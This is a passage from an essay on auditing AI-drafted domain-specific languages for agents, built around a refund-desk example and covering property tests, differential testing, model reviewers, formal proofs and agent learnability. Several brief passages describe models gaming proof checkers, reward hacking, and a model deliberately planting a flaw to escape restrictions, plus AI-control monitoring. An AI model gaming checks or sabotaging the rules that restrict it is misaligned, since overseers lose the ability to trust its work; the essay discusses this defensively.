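Doubling the amount of code raises output by only 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by 26 percent. Even with unlimited code, doubling the output would take about 59 percent more human work. The equal weights are illustrative, but with any weights there is a ceiling on how much more code can raise output, as long as the elasticity is below 1.

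The human work in this model includes much more than reviewing, so the study can't show how much of the gap between code and releases comes from reviewers. It also measures software quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, a group that would include most action languages.

Neither Demirer and colleagues nor He and colleagues studied people designing languages. A company produces pull requests every day, but the refund desk needs only one language, and a reviewer can spare an afternoon to read it. The comparison is closer if every domain gets its own language. Reading forty languages of 1,000 lines each just once would take 100 to 200 hours, and the reviewers may be people whose workload has already doubled. The company can train more reviewers, but it can't easily find a second person who knows how the refund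 desk works.

### Has the work only moved?

There is a good case that code generation has made auditing more work. A programmer who writes the validator by hand has to ask the manager what the limit covers, though nobody records that conversation as an audit. When a model writes the validator, somebody has to notice that the question needs asking, and Joshi warned that reviewing rarely prompts such questions.

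Saving time on programming didn't automatically lead the SQLite developer to better decisions. He noticed that he kept putting off important design decisions because the model could restructure code so quickly, and that the confusing code made it harder to think clearly in the meantime.

But this counts only the work of creating the language. Once people have audited it, they may no longer have to read every program that an agent writes in it. Joshi makes this point about his testing language in *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs*. A reviewer of a scenario in Java has to check dozens of incidental decisions that the DSL has already settled, such as when to advance the simulated clock and how to encode text.

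At the refund desk, the saving could be much larger. Suppose each of the agent's 2,000 programs a month has six lines. Reading 1,000 lines of trusted code then takes as long as reading about 170 of these programs, which the agent writes in less than three days. An 80-hour formal inspection takes about as long as reading six to twelve weeks of programs. After that period, the shop saves 30 to 60 hours of reading every month.

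Auditing the language saves work only if somebody would otherwise have read the programs. Many companies would let the agent write Python in a sandbox and read nothing. For them, the audit adds work but lowers risk. The audit also covers only what the language can guarantee. It can establish that no program refunds more than 200 euros, but somebody may still want to check whether the cups were really broken. And it applies only to the version of the language that the auditors read, so a new voucher statement needs its own audit.

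Auditing a language takes more time than it saves if people write only a few programs in it. If an astronomer writes a dozen six-line requests in a telescope language, a person can read all 72 lines in 10 to 20 minutes. Reading 1,000 lines of parser, validator and interpreter first would take 2.5 to 5 hours. The yage.ai author suggests that teams can now build a language for a few similar tasks and delete it afterwards. That may work for drafting, but a dozen programs are too few to make up for the time spent on an audit.

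### A record of who approved what

Cabot has a proposal that could make audits easier. Each concept in a language would have a list of the changes that people or agents had proposed for it, showing who proposed each change and who voted for it. If a team hasn't kept such a list, he suggests reconstructing part of it from the logs of the team's conversations with the model. An agent's suggestion would also have a confidence score, which could come from the agent itself or from its results on similar tasks.

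At the refund desk, the entry for the "message" statement might show that the model proposed free text, that the manager replaced it with three templates, and that she and the language engineer approved the result. If the model had added an optional bank account to the "refund" statement, that entry would show that the model proposed it and perhaps that nobody approved it, so the security reviewer could start there. If something goes wrong a year later, the director can also find out who accepted the statement and ask them why.

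Cabot didn't test the idea in his experiment, and its value depends on what an approval means. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests were approved without any comment. A record of such approvals would name the people responsible without showing that they had understood anything. The shop could require each approver to write a sentence about what they checked. For the "refund" statement, the manager might write that she had checked the limit for a whole run, and the security reviewer might write that he had traced where the money goes.

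The confidence score is harder to rely on. A model that has misread "refunds of more than 200 euros" may still give its validator full confidence, because the code correctly implements the misreading.

A list of the language's concepts also has no entry for a rule that nobody implemented. The faulty validator doesn't check the total, so the list has no entry for that check that the manager could approve or reject. The shop could avoid this by keeping a second list, with one entry for each sentence of the manager's description. Somebody would have to note next to the sentence about the 200 euros which lines of the validator enforce it and what period it covers, and the manager would have to sign the entry.

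## How much of the audit can tests, proofs and other models take over?

Once the manager has signed that the 200-euro limit covers a whole run, software can check that rule on far more programs than anyone could read. But every way of doing this still needs something from people:

| Method | What it can establish | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Property tests and fuzzing | A rule held for every program the test generated | The rule, and a way to generate realistic programs |
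| Differential testing | Two versions gave the same answer for every generated program | A second version, and a decision whenever the two disagree |
| Review by another model | The code has the faults that the model found | Someone to check the model's reports |
| Proof | A rule holds for every possible program | A precise specification, and trust in the proof tools |

### Ten thousand programs and a pretend bank

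A property test states a rule that should hold for all inputs, and software searches for an input that breaks the rule. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) gives the example of a function that sorts numbers. An ordinary test checks that the function turns 1, 3, 2 into 1, 2, 3. A property test gives the function many random lists and checks that no number in any result is larger than the next.

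At the refund desk, the most important property is that no accepted program pays out more than 200 euros. A test for it could work like this:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    generate a random program and random lists of orders
    if the validator accepts the program:
        run it with a pretend bank that only adds up the payments
        if the total is more than 200 euros:
            report the program
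```

Nobody has to work out the right answer for each program, because the pretend bank shows what it would have paid.

The faulty validator compared each refund separately with the limit. Suppose the test generates loops with a single refund of 1 to 200 whole euros and runs each loop over 1 to 10 orders. The faulty validator accepts all of these programs, but about 71 percent of them pay out more than 200 euros. The first five programs would expose the fault more than 99 percent of the time. Many testing tools then reduce the failing program to the simplest one they can find that still fails, in this case a refund of 101 euros for each of two orders. The language engineer can show the manager this example without explaining any code.

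Running 10,000 such programs takes very little compute. The effort goes into choosing the rule and writing the generator. If the model that misread the manager's sentence also writes the property, the property may test that no single refund exceeds 200 euros, and the faulty validator will pass. So the manager has to approve the property's wording.

One property isn't enough either, because a validator that rejected every program would satisfy it. The shop also needs to test that the validator accepts every program that pays out 200 euros or less and breaks no other rule. That test would catch the validator that required approval for every loop.

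The generator determines which faults the test can find. If every list has only one order, no loop pays out too much, and the test won't reveal the missing sum. If the generator always writes amounts like "45.00", the test won't reveal that the validator and the interpreter read "1.500" differently. The generator should also produce text that breaks the grammar, since Cedar's generators missed two parser bugs because they mostly produced correct syntax. And because the pretend bank replaces the refund primitive, someone has to test separately whether the real one confuses euros with cents or pays into the wrong account.

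### A second version of the validator

Differential testing works without anyone stating the rule, because if two validators disagree about a program, at least one is wrong. But the shop needs a second validator, which used to be expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the cost of writing a program N times at roughly N times the cost of writing it once, and notes that language models have greatly reduced that cost. At Carlini's 20 cents a line, a complete second implementation of the refund-desk language would cost only 200 dollars.

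The method works only if the two versions don't make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They worked from the same specification and weren't allowed to discuss the project with each other. They spent an average of about 48 hours each reading the specification, designing the program and debugging it.

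The programs then ran on a million random inputs, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of them. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. With independent failures, two programs that each failed on one input in a thousand would both fail on only one in a million. On some inputs, eight programs failed together. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had given them the most trouble.

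Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used the original specification with 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to a million random inputs. If the failure rates of the N programs are p1, p2 and so on, independence gives these probabilities for a single input:

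```
P(no program fails)   = (1 - p1) × (1 - p2) × ... × (1 - pN)
P(exactly one fails)  = the sum, over all programs i, of
                        pi × the product of (1 - pj) for all other programs j
P(two or more fail)   = 1 - P(no program fails) - P(exactly one fails)
```

For the 48 programs, this predicts that two or more will fail on about 115 inputs in a million. Ron and colleagues counted 429. They also found strong overlaps in failures between programs that different agents had written in different languages. Many of the shared failures came from places where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

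Extra versions still reduced failures. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs. With a majority vote of three programs, the average fell to 131, and 68 percent of all possible trios never failed. Ron and colleagues see these results as strong evidence for the method, though independent failures at the same rates would have given a trio less than one failure per million inputs.

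Shared mistakes are particularly hard to detect in validators, because a validator has only two possible answers. If two validators are both wrong about a refund program, they must have given the same answer, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. Two launch programs, by contrast, can both be wrong about an input and still produce different results, which would reveal the problem. Knight and Leveson specifically criticised treating a result as correct because two versions agree on it.

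Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. Suppose three models each write a validator from the sentence "Refunds of more than 200 euros need approval", and one validator adds up the refunds while the other two check each refund separately. A differential test will quickly find a program on which they disagree, such as one that refunds 60 euros for each of five parcels without approval. The manager then has to say which reading she meant, whereas a majority vote would have chosen the separate check even if she meant the total.

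The shop could also keep two validators running and send a program to a member of staff whenever the two disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a similar arrangement on the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. At the refund desk, a second validator would stop any excessive refund that only one of the two misses, but somebody would have to maintain both versions and handle the extra cases.

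### What it costs to have a model look for bugs

A model can also look for bugs without being told what to test. Maaz and colleagues built an agent that reads a Python library, works out what should be true of its code, writes property tests and reports the failures it judges to be bugs. For example, it found that a function in NumPy, a widely used numerical computing library, sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that contains only positive ones. The maintainers have adopted a fix.

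*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) reports the cost of finding bugs with an AI agent. The agent, using Claude Opus 4.1, examined 933 modules in 100 packages and wrote 984 bug reports for 5,474 dollars, or 5.56 dollars a report. The researchers checked 50 of the reports and judged 56 percent to be valid bugs, and 32 percent to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. At that rate, a bug worth reporting cost about 17 dollars to find, though a sample of 50 leaves a wide margin of error.

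At the paper's average of 5.87 dollars per module, examining the refund desk's parser, validator, interpreter and primitives would cost about 23 dollars. Checking the resulting bug reports would cost more. In a later round, Maaz and colleagues paid experts to examine the most serious reports, which took an average of one hour per bug. If every report took that long, at 80 dollars an hour, the shop would pay about 250 dollars for human checking per bug worth reporting, about 14 times the model's cost per such bug.

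A team checking its own code might be faster, since Maaz and colleagues took extra care not to bother maintainers with false alarms. Ranking the reports with a model also helped a lot. Of the 21 reports with the highest scores, 17 were valid and worth reporting. But reports can be hard to judge. In the initial review of the 50 reports, the reviewers' agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement.

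Sometimes only the people responsible for the code can decide whether a behavior is a fault. The agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter didn't always return a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended because of a difference between calendars. At the refund desk, a model might report that customers can get their money back without returning the broken cup, and only the manager would know whether that is wrong.

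*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) reports newer results from an agent running on Claude Opus 5. In 742 sessions, each aimed at one part of a program, the agent found 180 bugs that the researchers reviewed and reported. The developers have so far confirmed 109, of which 65 were new.

Of the software in the study, databases are the closest thing to an action language, because they parse and run programs in a query language. They yielded only 0.02 confirmed new bugs per session, compared with 0.09 for all the software in the study. This could rise to 0.13 if the developers confirm all 26 reports that are still open, but it can take a long time to settle whether a model has found a real bug.

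Models can do some of the checking as well. Static analysers, which examine code without running it, produce many false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model could assess an alarm for 0.1 to 12 cents, while people needed about 20 minutes. It concludes that a model can replace at least one round of human review.

A program that demonstrates a fault is more convincing than a second opinion. *AnyPoC* (2026), which calls human checking the bottleneck of AI bug-finding, has models support their bug reports with a test that anyone can run. For the refund desk, a report that the validator lets too much money through should come with a program that makes it do so. The engineer can run that program with the pretend bank and know within seconds whether the report is true. The paper also warns of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the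 check without doing the job, so the engineer should run the program against the original validator, which the reporting model must not be able to change.

These methods deal with false alarms. If a model reports no faults, there may be none, or it may have misread the manager's sentence in the same way the model that wrote the validator did.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

The shop could use a model from another company as the reviewer, but this helps less than one might expect because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, with 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60 percent of the time. They would have agreed a third of the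 time if they had picked at random among the three incorrect options.

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Someone who picks the two best models may therefore get two that make many of the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what happens when one model marks another's answers. They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply rise with accuracy, since two very good models agree on most questions because both are right. They started from this formula:

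```
similarity = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

In the simplest version of the similarity measure, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of questions. If they actually agree on 91 percent, their similarity is (0.91 - 0.82) / (1 - 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model prefers, and how strongly.

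All nine models that Goel and colleagues used as judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family, for instance, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

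This evidence comes from multiple-choice questions rather than code reviews, and from models dating from 2025 or earlier. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common might agree more than a third of the time. But the launch programs that Ron and colleagues tested show the same tendency in code.

Suppose a reviewing model misses 20 of 100 faults. A second reviewer with the same miss rate and independent errors would leave 4. If it instead misses half of the faults the first one missed, 10 remain. The pretend bank would probably help more than a third reviewer, because it adds up payments without interpreting the manager's sentence.

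### Proving the limit for every program

A property test checks the limit on 10,000 programs. A proof can establish it for every program the language allows:

```
for every program P and all lists of orders:
    if the validator accepts P, then running P pays out at most 200 euros
```

This is the same property as in the test, but it now covers every case instead of a random sample. Someone has to write it in a language such as Dafny, Verus or Lean, in which software can check proofs about code. A model can then write the validator, the interpreter and the proof, and the proof checker accepts or rejects the result. If the checker accepts it, a reviewer can know that the limit holds without reading the validator's or interpreter's code, but still has to read the statement of the property and the definitions of its terms, such as what counts as paying out.

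Such proofs used to take too much labour for most software. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested how well models can write them. Vericoding is their term for generating code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. For each task, a model received the specification, wrote the code and the proof, and normally had five attempts to correct errors the checker reported.

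| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved by the best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| Tasks solved by at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |

The best single model was Claude Opus 4.1 for Dafny and GPT-5 for the other two, so newer models would probably do better. On a related task, proving that existing Dafny programs are correct, the best result for a single model had risen from 68 to 89 percent in just over a year. Most of the solutions took fewer than 100 lines, which may be enough for a validator like the refund desk's. The shop can easily tell when a model has failed, because it won't have a proof that the checker accepts.

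A successful proof is harder to judge. The models' solutions sometimes included tricks to get around the checker, such as an instruction to assume something false, from which anything can be proved. Bursuc and colleagues used software to detect such tricks and kept the models from changing the specification. They then examined a sample of successful solutions by hand. In roughly 9 percent, the specification was too weak, and another 15 percent involved a bad translation from another language. The proofs in these cases were valid, but they did not prove what the original task required.

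This matters more when a model also writes the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 with an existing method for generating verified code. The Dafny checker accepted 99.1 percent of the programs for one set of simple coding tasks. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs did not specify what their result should be, so the checker had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9 percent referred to a condition from a separate specification.

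That 1.9 percent is a strict count, because a program can also state a meaningful condition within its own code. The 99.1 percent figure was misleading, but Vempaty and colleagues point out that the method they reproduced was working as designed. Its prompt gave the model an example with tests to run and no general condition to prove.

In their own system, every proof has to refer to the specification. Even so, 11 to 15 percent of the verified programs failed hidden tests, which can happen when the specification is too weak. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a result that isn't negative. A function that always returns zero meets this specification, and the checker accepts the proof.

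People can test a specification before writing a proof. Vempaty and colleagues describe a check from another benchmark that turns the specification into a small program and runs it on right and wrong results. The manager could supply a few of each. If the draft specification allows a payment of 60 euros for each of five parcels, it is wrong, however good the proof. The check can catch that mistake only if she thinks of an example that exposes it.

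Few engineers are trained to write formal specifications, a shortage that *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) names as a barrier to using tools like Dafny. A proof may also save an auditor only a little reading on the refund limit, because a validator for it needs little more code than its specification. A proof saves much more reading when the rule is short and the code is long, as with a parser or an interpreter.

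### A parser that nobody has to read

Parsers are a good target for proof because they all do much the same thing. EverParse takes a description of a binary data format, written in a small language called 3D, and generates a C parser with a proof that it accepts exactly the messages the description allows. Anyone who trusts EverParse can read the description instead of the C code.

Writing the descriptions is still slow. One set of about 5,000 lines for Microsoft products took 18 months of careful work. Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *3DGen*, had GPT-4 agents write them for 20 internet formats, using the official documents that define each one. The process went as follows:

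1. The agents read the official document and draft a description in 3D.
2. A checker reports errors of syntax and type, and the agents correct them.
3. Another tool analyses the draft and generates messages that it should accept or reject.
4. Wireshark, an established program for analysing network traffic, decides which of these messages are valid.
5. If the draft and Wireshark disagree, the agents revise the draft.
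6. EverParse turns the finished description into a verified parser.

For 9 of the 20 formats, the agents produced a description that matched Wireshark's answers. For the other 11, the official documents contained rules that Wireshark didn't enforce. After two of the researchers corrected the test answers by hand, the agents had a passing description for every format. Current models would probably need fewer corrections than GPT-4 did, but somebody would still have to notice when Wireshark was wrong.

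For eight of the formats, the agents had produced more than one description that passed the tests, but in seven of these cases the descriptions differed in which messages they accepted. One description of ARP, a format that computers use to find each other on a local network, allowed any amount of extra data at the end of a message. It passed because no test included an invalid message of that kind.

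The researchers could find such differences automatically because 3D is small enough for software to analyse completely. Given two descriptions, their tool looks for a message that one accepts and the other rejects. If there is none, it can usually prove that the two are equivalent, which is much stronger evidence than agreement on a million random messages. The researchers also compared the drafts with seven descriptions written by people. In three cases the human description was wrong, and in two the agents' description agreed with Wireshark but was missing a rule.

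Fakhoury and colleagues stress that the description still needs an audit. For example, a person could easily write a number's two bytes in the wrong order, and EverParse would produce a verified parser for the wrong format.

EverParse handles binary formats, so the refund desk couldn't use it for the text its agent writes. With a similar tool for text, the language engineer could read the eight-line grammar instead of the parser. A company with forty action languages would benefit more, since its auditors could examine one generator instead of forty parsers. The tool wouldn't flag that LIST accepts "all_orders", so someone would still have to notice that.

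### What a proof leaves out

The file compression library lean-zip shows both how much a proof can guarantee and the limits of that guarantee. AI agents wrote the library in Lean, along with proofs about it. One proof establishes that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data exactly. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that the work took about 660 sessions with Claude Code over two months. At roughly $10 a session, as in Carlini's project, that would cost about $6,600, though sessions can vary widely in length.

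The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent was told to look for faults in lean-zip with the proofs and documentation removed. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, trying more than 105 million inputs. They found no memory errors in the verified code, which is impressive because programs of this kind have often had them.

They did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads the structure of an archive, which had no proofs. This code didn't check the file size stated in the archive, so a 156-byte file could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other bug could overwrite memory. It was in Lean's own runtime, the code every Lean program needs to run.

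The refund desk's primitives would also be outside the proof. A proof can show that the interpreter calls the refund primitive with amounts that add up to at most 200 euros. But it has to assume that the primitive pays each amount to the right person, because the proof doesn't cover the bank's software.

The software that checks proofs can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in mathematics. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the part that checks proofs. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* says that Lean's developers released a fix one hour after someone reported the bug. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting a very short bogus proof of the theorem, whose real proof is very long.

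Bugs that let a proof checker accept a false proof are rare, and a validator's specification is far more likely to be wrong than its proof is to depend on such a bug. But a model that keeps submitting proofs until the checker accepts one may eventually find a bug in the checker. Lean can export its proofs for a second, independent checker to examine, which makes it less likely that one bug will let a false proof through.

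### If the model leaves a flaw on purpose

All of these experiments tested for accidental mistakes. A model that drafts a language might also leave a flaw in it deliberately, because someone manipulated the model or because its training gave it unintended aims. The concern is greatest when the model will later be restricted by the language it drafted.

Random tests are much worse at finding a deliberate flaw. The missing sum shows up in most loops, but someone could write a validator that ignores the limit for just one order number in 100 million. A test with a million random programs, each with one order number, would miss that flaw about 99 percent of the time. A person reading the code might notice the exception, or a coverage tool might show that one line never ran.

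If the drafting model also writes the tests, it can leave out the one that would expose a flaw in its draft, so the shop should have someone else write the properties and keep them hidden from that model. Researchers in AI control, which tries to keep AI systems safe even if they work against their users, have a weaker but more trusted model check a stronger model's code. Bursuc and colleagues note that this check gives no formal guarantee.

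A proof offers better protection because it shows that a rule holds for every program, with no exception for a single order number. This protection depends on the drafting model being unable to weaken the specification or interfere with the checker. It also covers only the rules in the specification. If the manager never wrote that an order may be refunded only once, a model could deliberately allow repeat refunds and still deliver a valid proof of everything she asked for.

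## What does the language cost once agents use it?

A language is useless if the agent can't write it, even if its validator is flawless. The refund desk's language exists only at this shop, so the agent has to learn it from the prompt. The shop pays for that part of the prompt every time the agent runs, and there is an additional cost whenever the language changes.

### An agent that has never seen the language

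Kiran Gopinathan, who works on programming languages, argues in *Programming Language Design in the Era of LLMs* that models have made new DSLs harder to justify. He cites 2024 results in which StarCoderBase-15B, a code-writing model, did far worse at programming tasks in languages that made up little of its training data. Those were established languages with many users, so he expects models to do even worse at writing a DSL. A team used to have to consider only the work of designing the language and its tools. Now the language's users also give up a model's help, so he says the opportunity cost of a DSL "has just doubled".

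He doesn't calculate that doubling, but the problem could be worse for an action language than he suggests. People can still write an ordinary DSL by hand if models are bad at it, but at the refund desk the agent is supposed to write the action language.

Newer and much larger models than StarCoderBase have the same weakness. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on Form, a language for symbolic algebra. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program on one of the benchmarks, including GLM-5.2, which has 756 billion parameters. On 32 self-contained problems that resemble symbolic programming in other languages, GLM-5.3 completed 46.9 percent without documentation. A model can therefore solve some problems in an unfamiliar language when they resemble problems in other languages.

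In practice, though, the refund agent would have instructions. Willison (2025) has a hunch that models make it easier for a new language to gain users, because most languages differ from existing ones in only a few details. He thinks a few thousand tokens of explanation and examples are often enough, especially if the agent can check its code with a compiler or a linter (a program that flags likely mistakes) and try again.

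*A Language For Agents* (Ronacher, 2026) agrees with Gopinathan that agents do much better in languages they know from training. But in Ronacher's experience, the tools and how often the language changes matter too. Zig changes quickly and seems rare in the training data, yet agents write it passably if he points them to the right documentation. Swift is common in the training data, but agents struggle with the tools for building Mac and iPhone apps. He would like agents to have one command that checks everything and either succeeds or fails.

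At the refund desk, the validator could provide that command. An error message such as "this program would refund 225 euros and the limit is 200" shows the agent what to change, whereas "invalid program" leaves it to guess what went wrong. The more detailed message also reveals the limit to a manipulated agent, which does no harm as long as the limit is right.

Some experimental evidence supports Willison's approach. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026), an agent learned Cangjie, a programming language unfamiliar to the models, by exploring its documentation and trying out code. This worked better than fine-tuning a model or automatically adding passages of documentation to its prompt. But the method depends on well-structured documentation and informative feedback, and somebody has to create both for a new action language.

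Microsoft's *AI Coding Agents and Domain-Specific Languages* (2025) recommends writing down a language's syntax rules, naming conventions, forbidden constructs and domain concepts for the agent, along with three to five well-commented examples. It says accuracy on DSLs often starts below 20 percent and can reach 85 percent with such help, but it doesn't name the research behind these figures. In one Microsoft project, models given the grammar produced answers with the right structure but still invented things.

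A model can draft the guide for the refund desk in a minute. Somebody still has to check it against the validator, because a guide that wrongly applies the 200-euro limit to each refund would lead the agent to write programs that the validator rejects.

### How far does a short guide get an agent?

The most encouraging experiment, in *Anka* (Al Mazrouei, 2025), tests a DSL of the same name for filtering, combining and summarising tables of data. Anka has only one way to write each operation and requires a name for every intermediate result, as in "FILTER orders WHERE amount > 1000 INTO large_orders". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model with no prior exposure to Anka, received a guide of about 100 lines. For each task, it then wrote ten programs in Anka and ten in Python.

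Of the Anka programs, 99.9 percent had valid syntax. A task counted as solved if at least half of the ten programs gave the right result:

| | Tasks | Anka | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to five operations in a row | 10 | 100% | 60% |
| The other reported categories | 70 | 95.2% | 95.7% |
| All reported categories | 80 | 95.8% | 91.2% |

The middle row follows from the results for the individual categories. Anka's entire lead comes from ten tasks, four of which the model solved in Anka but not in Python. On the same ten tasks, GPT-4o-mini scored 86.7 percent in Anka and 60 percent in Python. Many of the faulty Python programs reused a variable name and lost an intermediate result, which Anka's compulsory names are meant to prevent.

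The benchmark has 100 tasks, but the results table omits 20 that were meant to provoke common errors, and the overall figures match the average of the other 80. Al Mazrouei designed both the language and the benchmark, and he acknowledges that the tasks may favour Anka. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes in Python, so Anka's lead over Python may have disappeared. Its high rate of valid syntax is more likely to last, since it came from a small model with a short guide.

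A harder test suggests that this rate depends heavily on the language. Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, gave ten models the grammar of a language for moving a robot around a grid. The models had to translate instructions such as "repeat this five times" into programs. In the main experiment, meaningless words like "v_xkqm" replaced keywords such as "loop", and loops and conditions could be nested up to ten levels deep. These are the results for five of the models on 200 instructions:

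| Model | Valid syntax | Robot ends up in the right state | Program has exactly the right structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.5% | 60.0% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0% | 60.5% | 6.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 44.5% | 38.5% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.0% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is too strict for most purposes. If the instructions read "4 plus 3 steps" and the model writes 7, the structure is wrong but the robot does the same thing. The final-state column can be too lenient, because each program ran from only one starting position. A program that leaves out a condition can still reach the right square if the condition makes no difference from that position.

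Li and colleagues then varied the language for one model, Mimo-V2-flash. The share of its programs that were valid fell from 42 percent with two levels of nesting to 10 percent with twenty. At ten levels, using ordinary English keywords raised the share from 21.5 to 24.5 percent. Giving the model between one and five worked examples didn't help. Letting it reason before it answered raised the share from 9.5 to 42 percent at two levels.

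The refund desk's language is closer to Anka than to the robot's language. Its five statements use English words, and nested loops should be rare. Its guide would also explain what each statement does, while the robot's models had only a grammar. But if the shop added conditions, arithmetic and deep nesting, its language would become more like the robot's.

Gopinathan suggests helping the model another way, by letting it write in a restricted form of Python that software translates into the DSL. The shop's agent could write "refund(35.00)", which looks like Python, but the parser would accept only the five permitted operations. The agent might waste attempts on other Python features, expecting them to work.

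### Blocking mistakes while the agent writes

A model writes one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that can't lead to a valid program. After the word "message", the refund agent could continue only with "apology", "refund_sent" or "need_details". This prevents syntax errors, but the agent can still pick the wrong template.

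*Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (Chen, Babikian and Hernández López, 2026) measured how much this helps with four existing DSLs. One, CLEVR, expresses questions about pictures as programs. For "What color is the cube?", the program takes all the objects in the picture, keeps the cubes, checks that there is exactly one, and looks up its colour. Another, Block, describes arrangements of coloured blocks.

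The researchers call a program consistent if it also obeys the language's rules beyond the grammar, such as one against comparing a block's height with a colour. Their own method checks these rules while the model writes. Whenever the model finishes a part of the program, a solver works out whether a consistent program is still possible. If not, the model goes back to the last point where one was and tries again.

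| | Valid syntax | Consistent | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CLEVR** | | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unconstrained | 93.1% | 64.8% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grammar enforced | 99.8% | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grammar and rules enforced | 99.9% | 77.0% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.5, unconstrained | 100% | 82.9% | 82.2% |
| **Block** | | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unconstrained | 78.9% | 76.9% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grammar enforced | 100% | 94.9% | 51.5% |
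| Llama 3.3 70B, grammar and rules enforced | 100% | 99.4% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.5, unconstrained | 99.2% | 95.5% | 57.9% |

Enforcing the grammar almost eliminated syntax errors but made the results on CLEVR worse, perhaps because it pushed Llama into continuations it handled badly. On Block, nearly every final program was consistent, but almost half still gave the wrong result. GPT-5.5 did better than Llama without any constraints, though it also got many Block programs wrong.

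These models ran with reasoning mode off, so they can probably do better. The experiment also had no Python version to compare against, so some of the wrong programs may come from difficult descriptions rather than the unfamiliar language.

When a program has a syntax error or breaks a rule, the parser or validator catches it, and the shop that runs the agent pays only for another attempt. If half of all programs failed these checks and each attempt were independent, the agent would need two attempts on average. A valid program that refunds the wrong order costs the shop more, because it passes both checks and the money is paid out.

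Names often cause such trouble. In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe programs with valid syntax that refer to things that don't exist, such as a missing database column. Their system makes the model choose each name from a list of those that exist at that moment. On one set of database queries, this raised the share with the right result from 76 to 100 percent. The system generated text 10.6 to 17.8 percent more slowly than an established tool for enforcing grammars.

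More capable models don't necessarily avoid these errors. When asked for code in TileLang, a language for programming graphics processors, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept using a term from a closely related language. At the refund desk, a list of existing order numbers would keep the agent from inventing one, but not from refunding order 4471 instead of 4417 if both exist.

Constrained decoding also needs the model's token probabilities, and Chen and colleagues note that providers of closed models typically don't offer full access to them. A team using such a model can instead let the agent finish its program and then send it the validator's message. The validator has to run even with constrained decoding, because the decoding software isn't part of the trusted code.

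### A small addition and the old rules

Once agents use a language, its rejected programs accumulate into a list of features it lacks. Somebody has to sort that list, because some of the features would be useful, while others reflect habits from Python or SQL or are capabilities that the designers left out on purpose.

Confit SQL, Firetiger's restricted version of SQL, gained the keyword BETWEEN in about 100 lines of code. In SQL, "amount BETWEEN 10 AND 20" means the same as "amount >= 10 AND amount <= 20". It only abbreviates something that two comparisons can already express, so it is about as harmless as a new feature can be. Even so, an auditor of a language like this one would have to check several parts again:

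| Part | What to check |
|---|---|
| Parser | In "amount BETWEEN 10 AND 20 AND paid = true", the first AND belongs to BETWEEN and the second joins two conditions |
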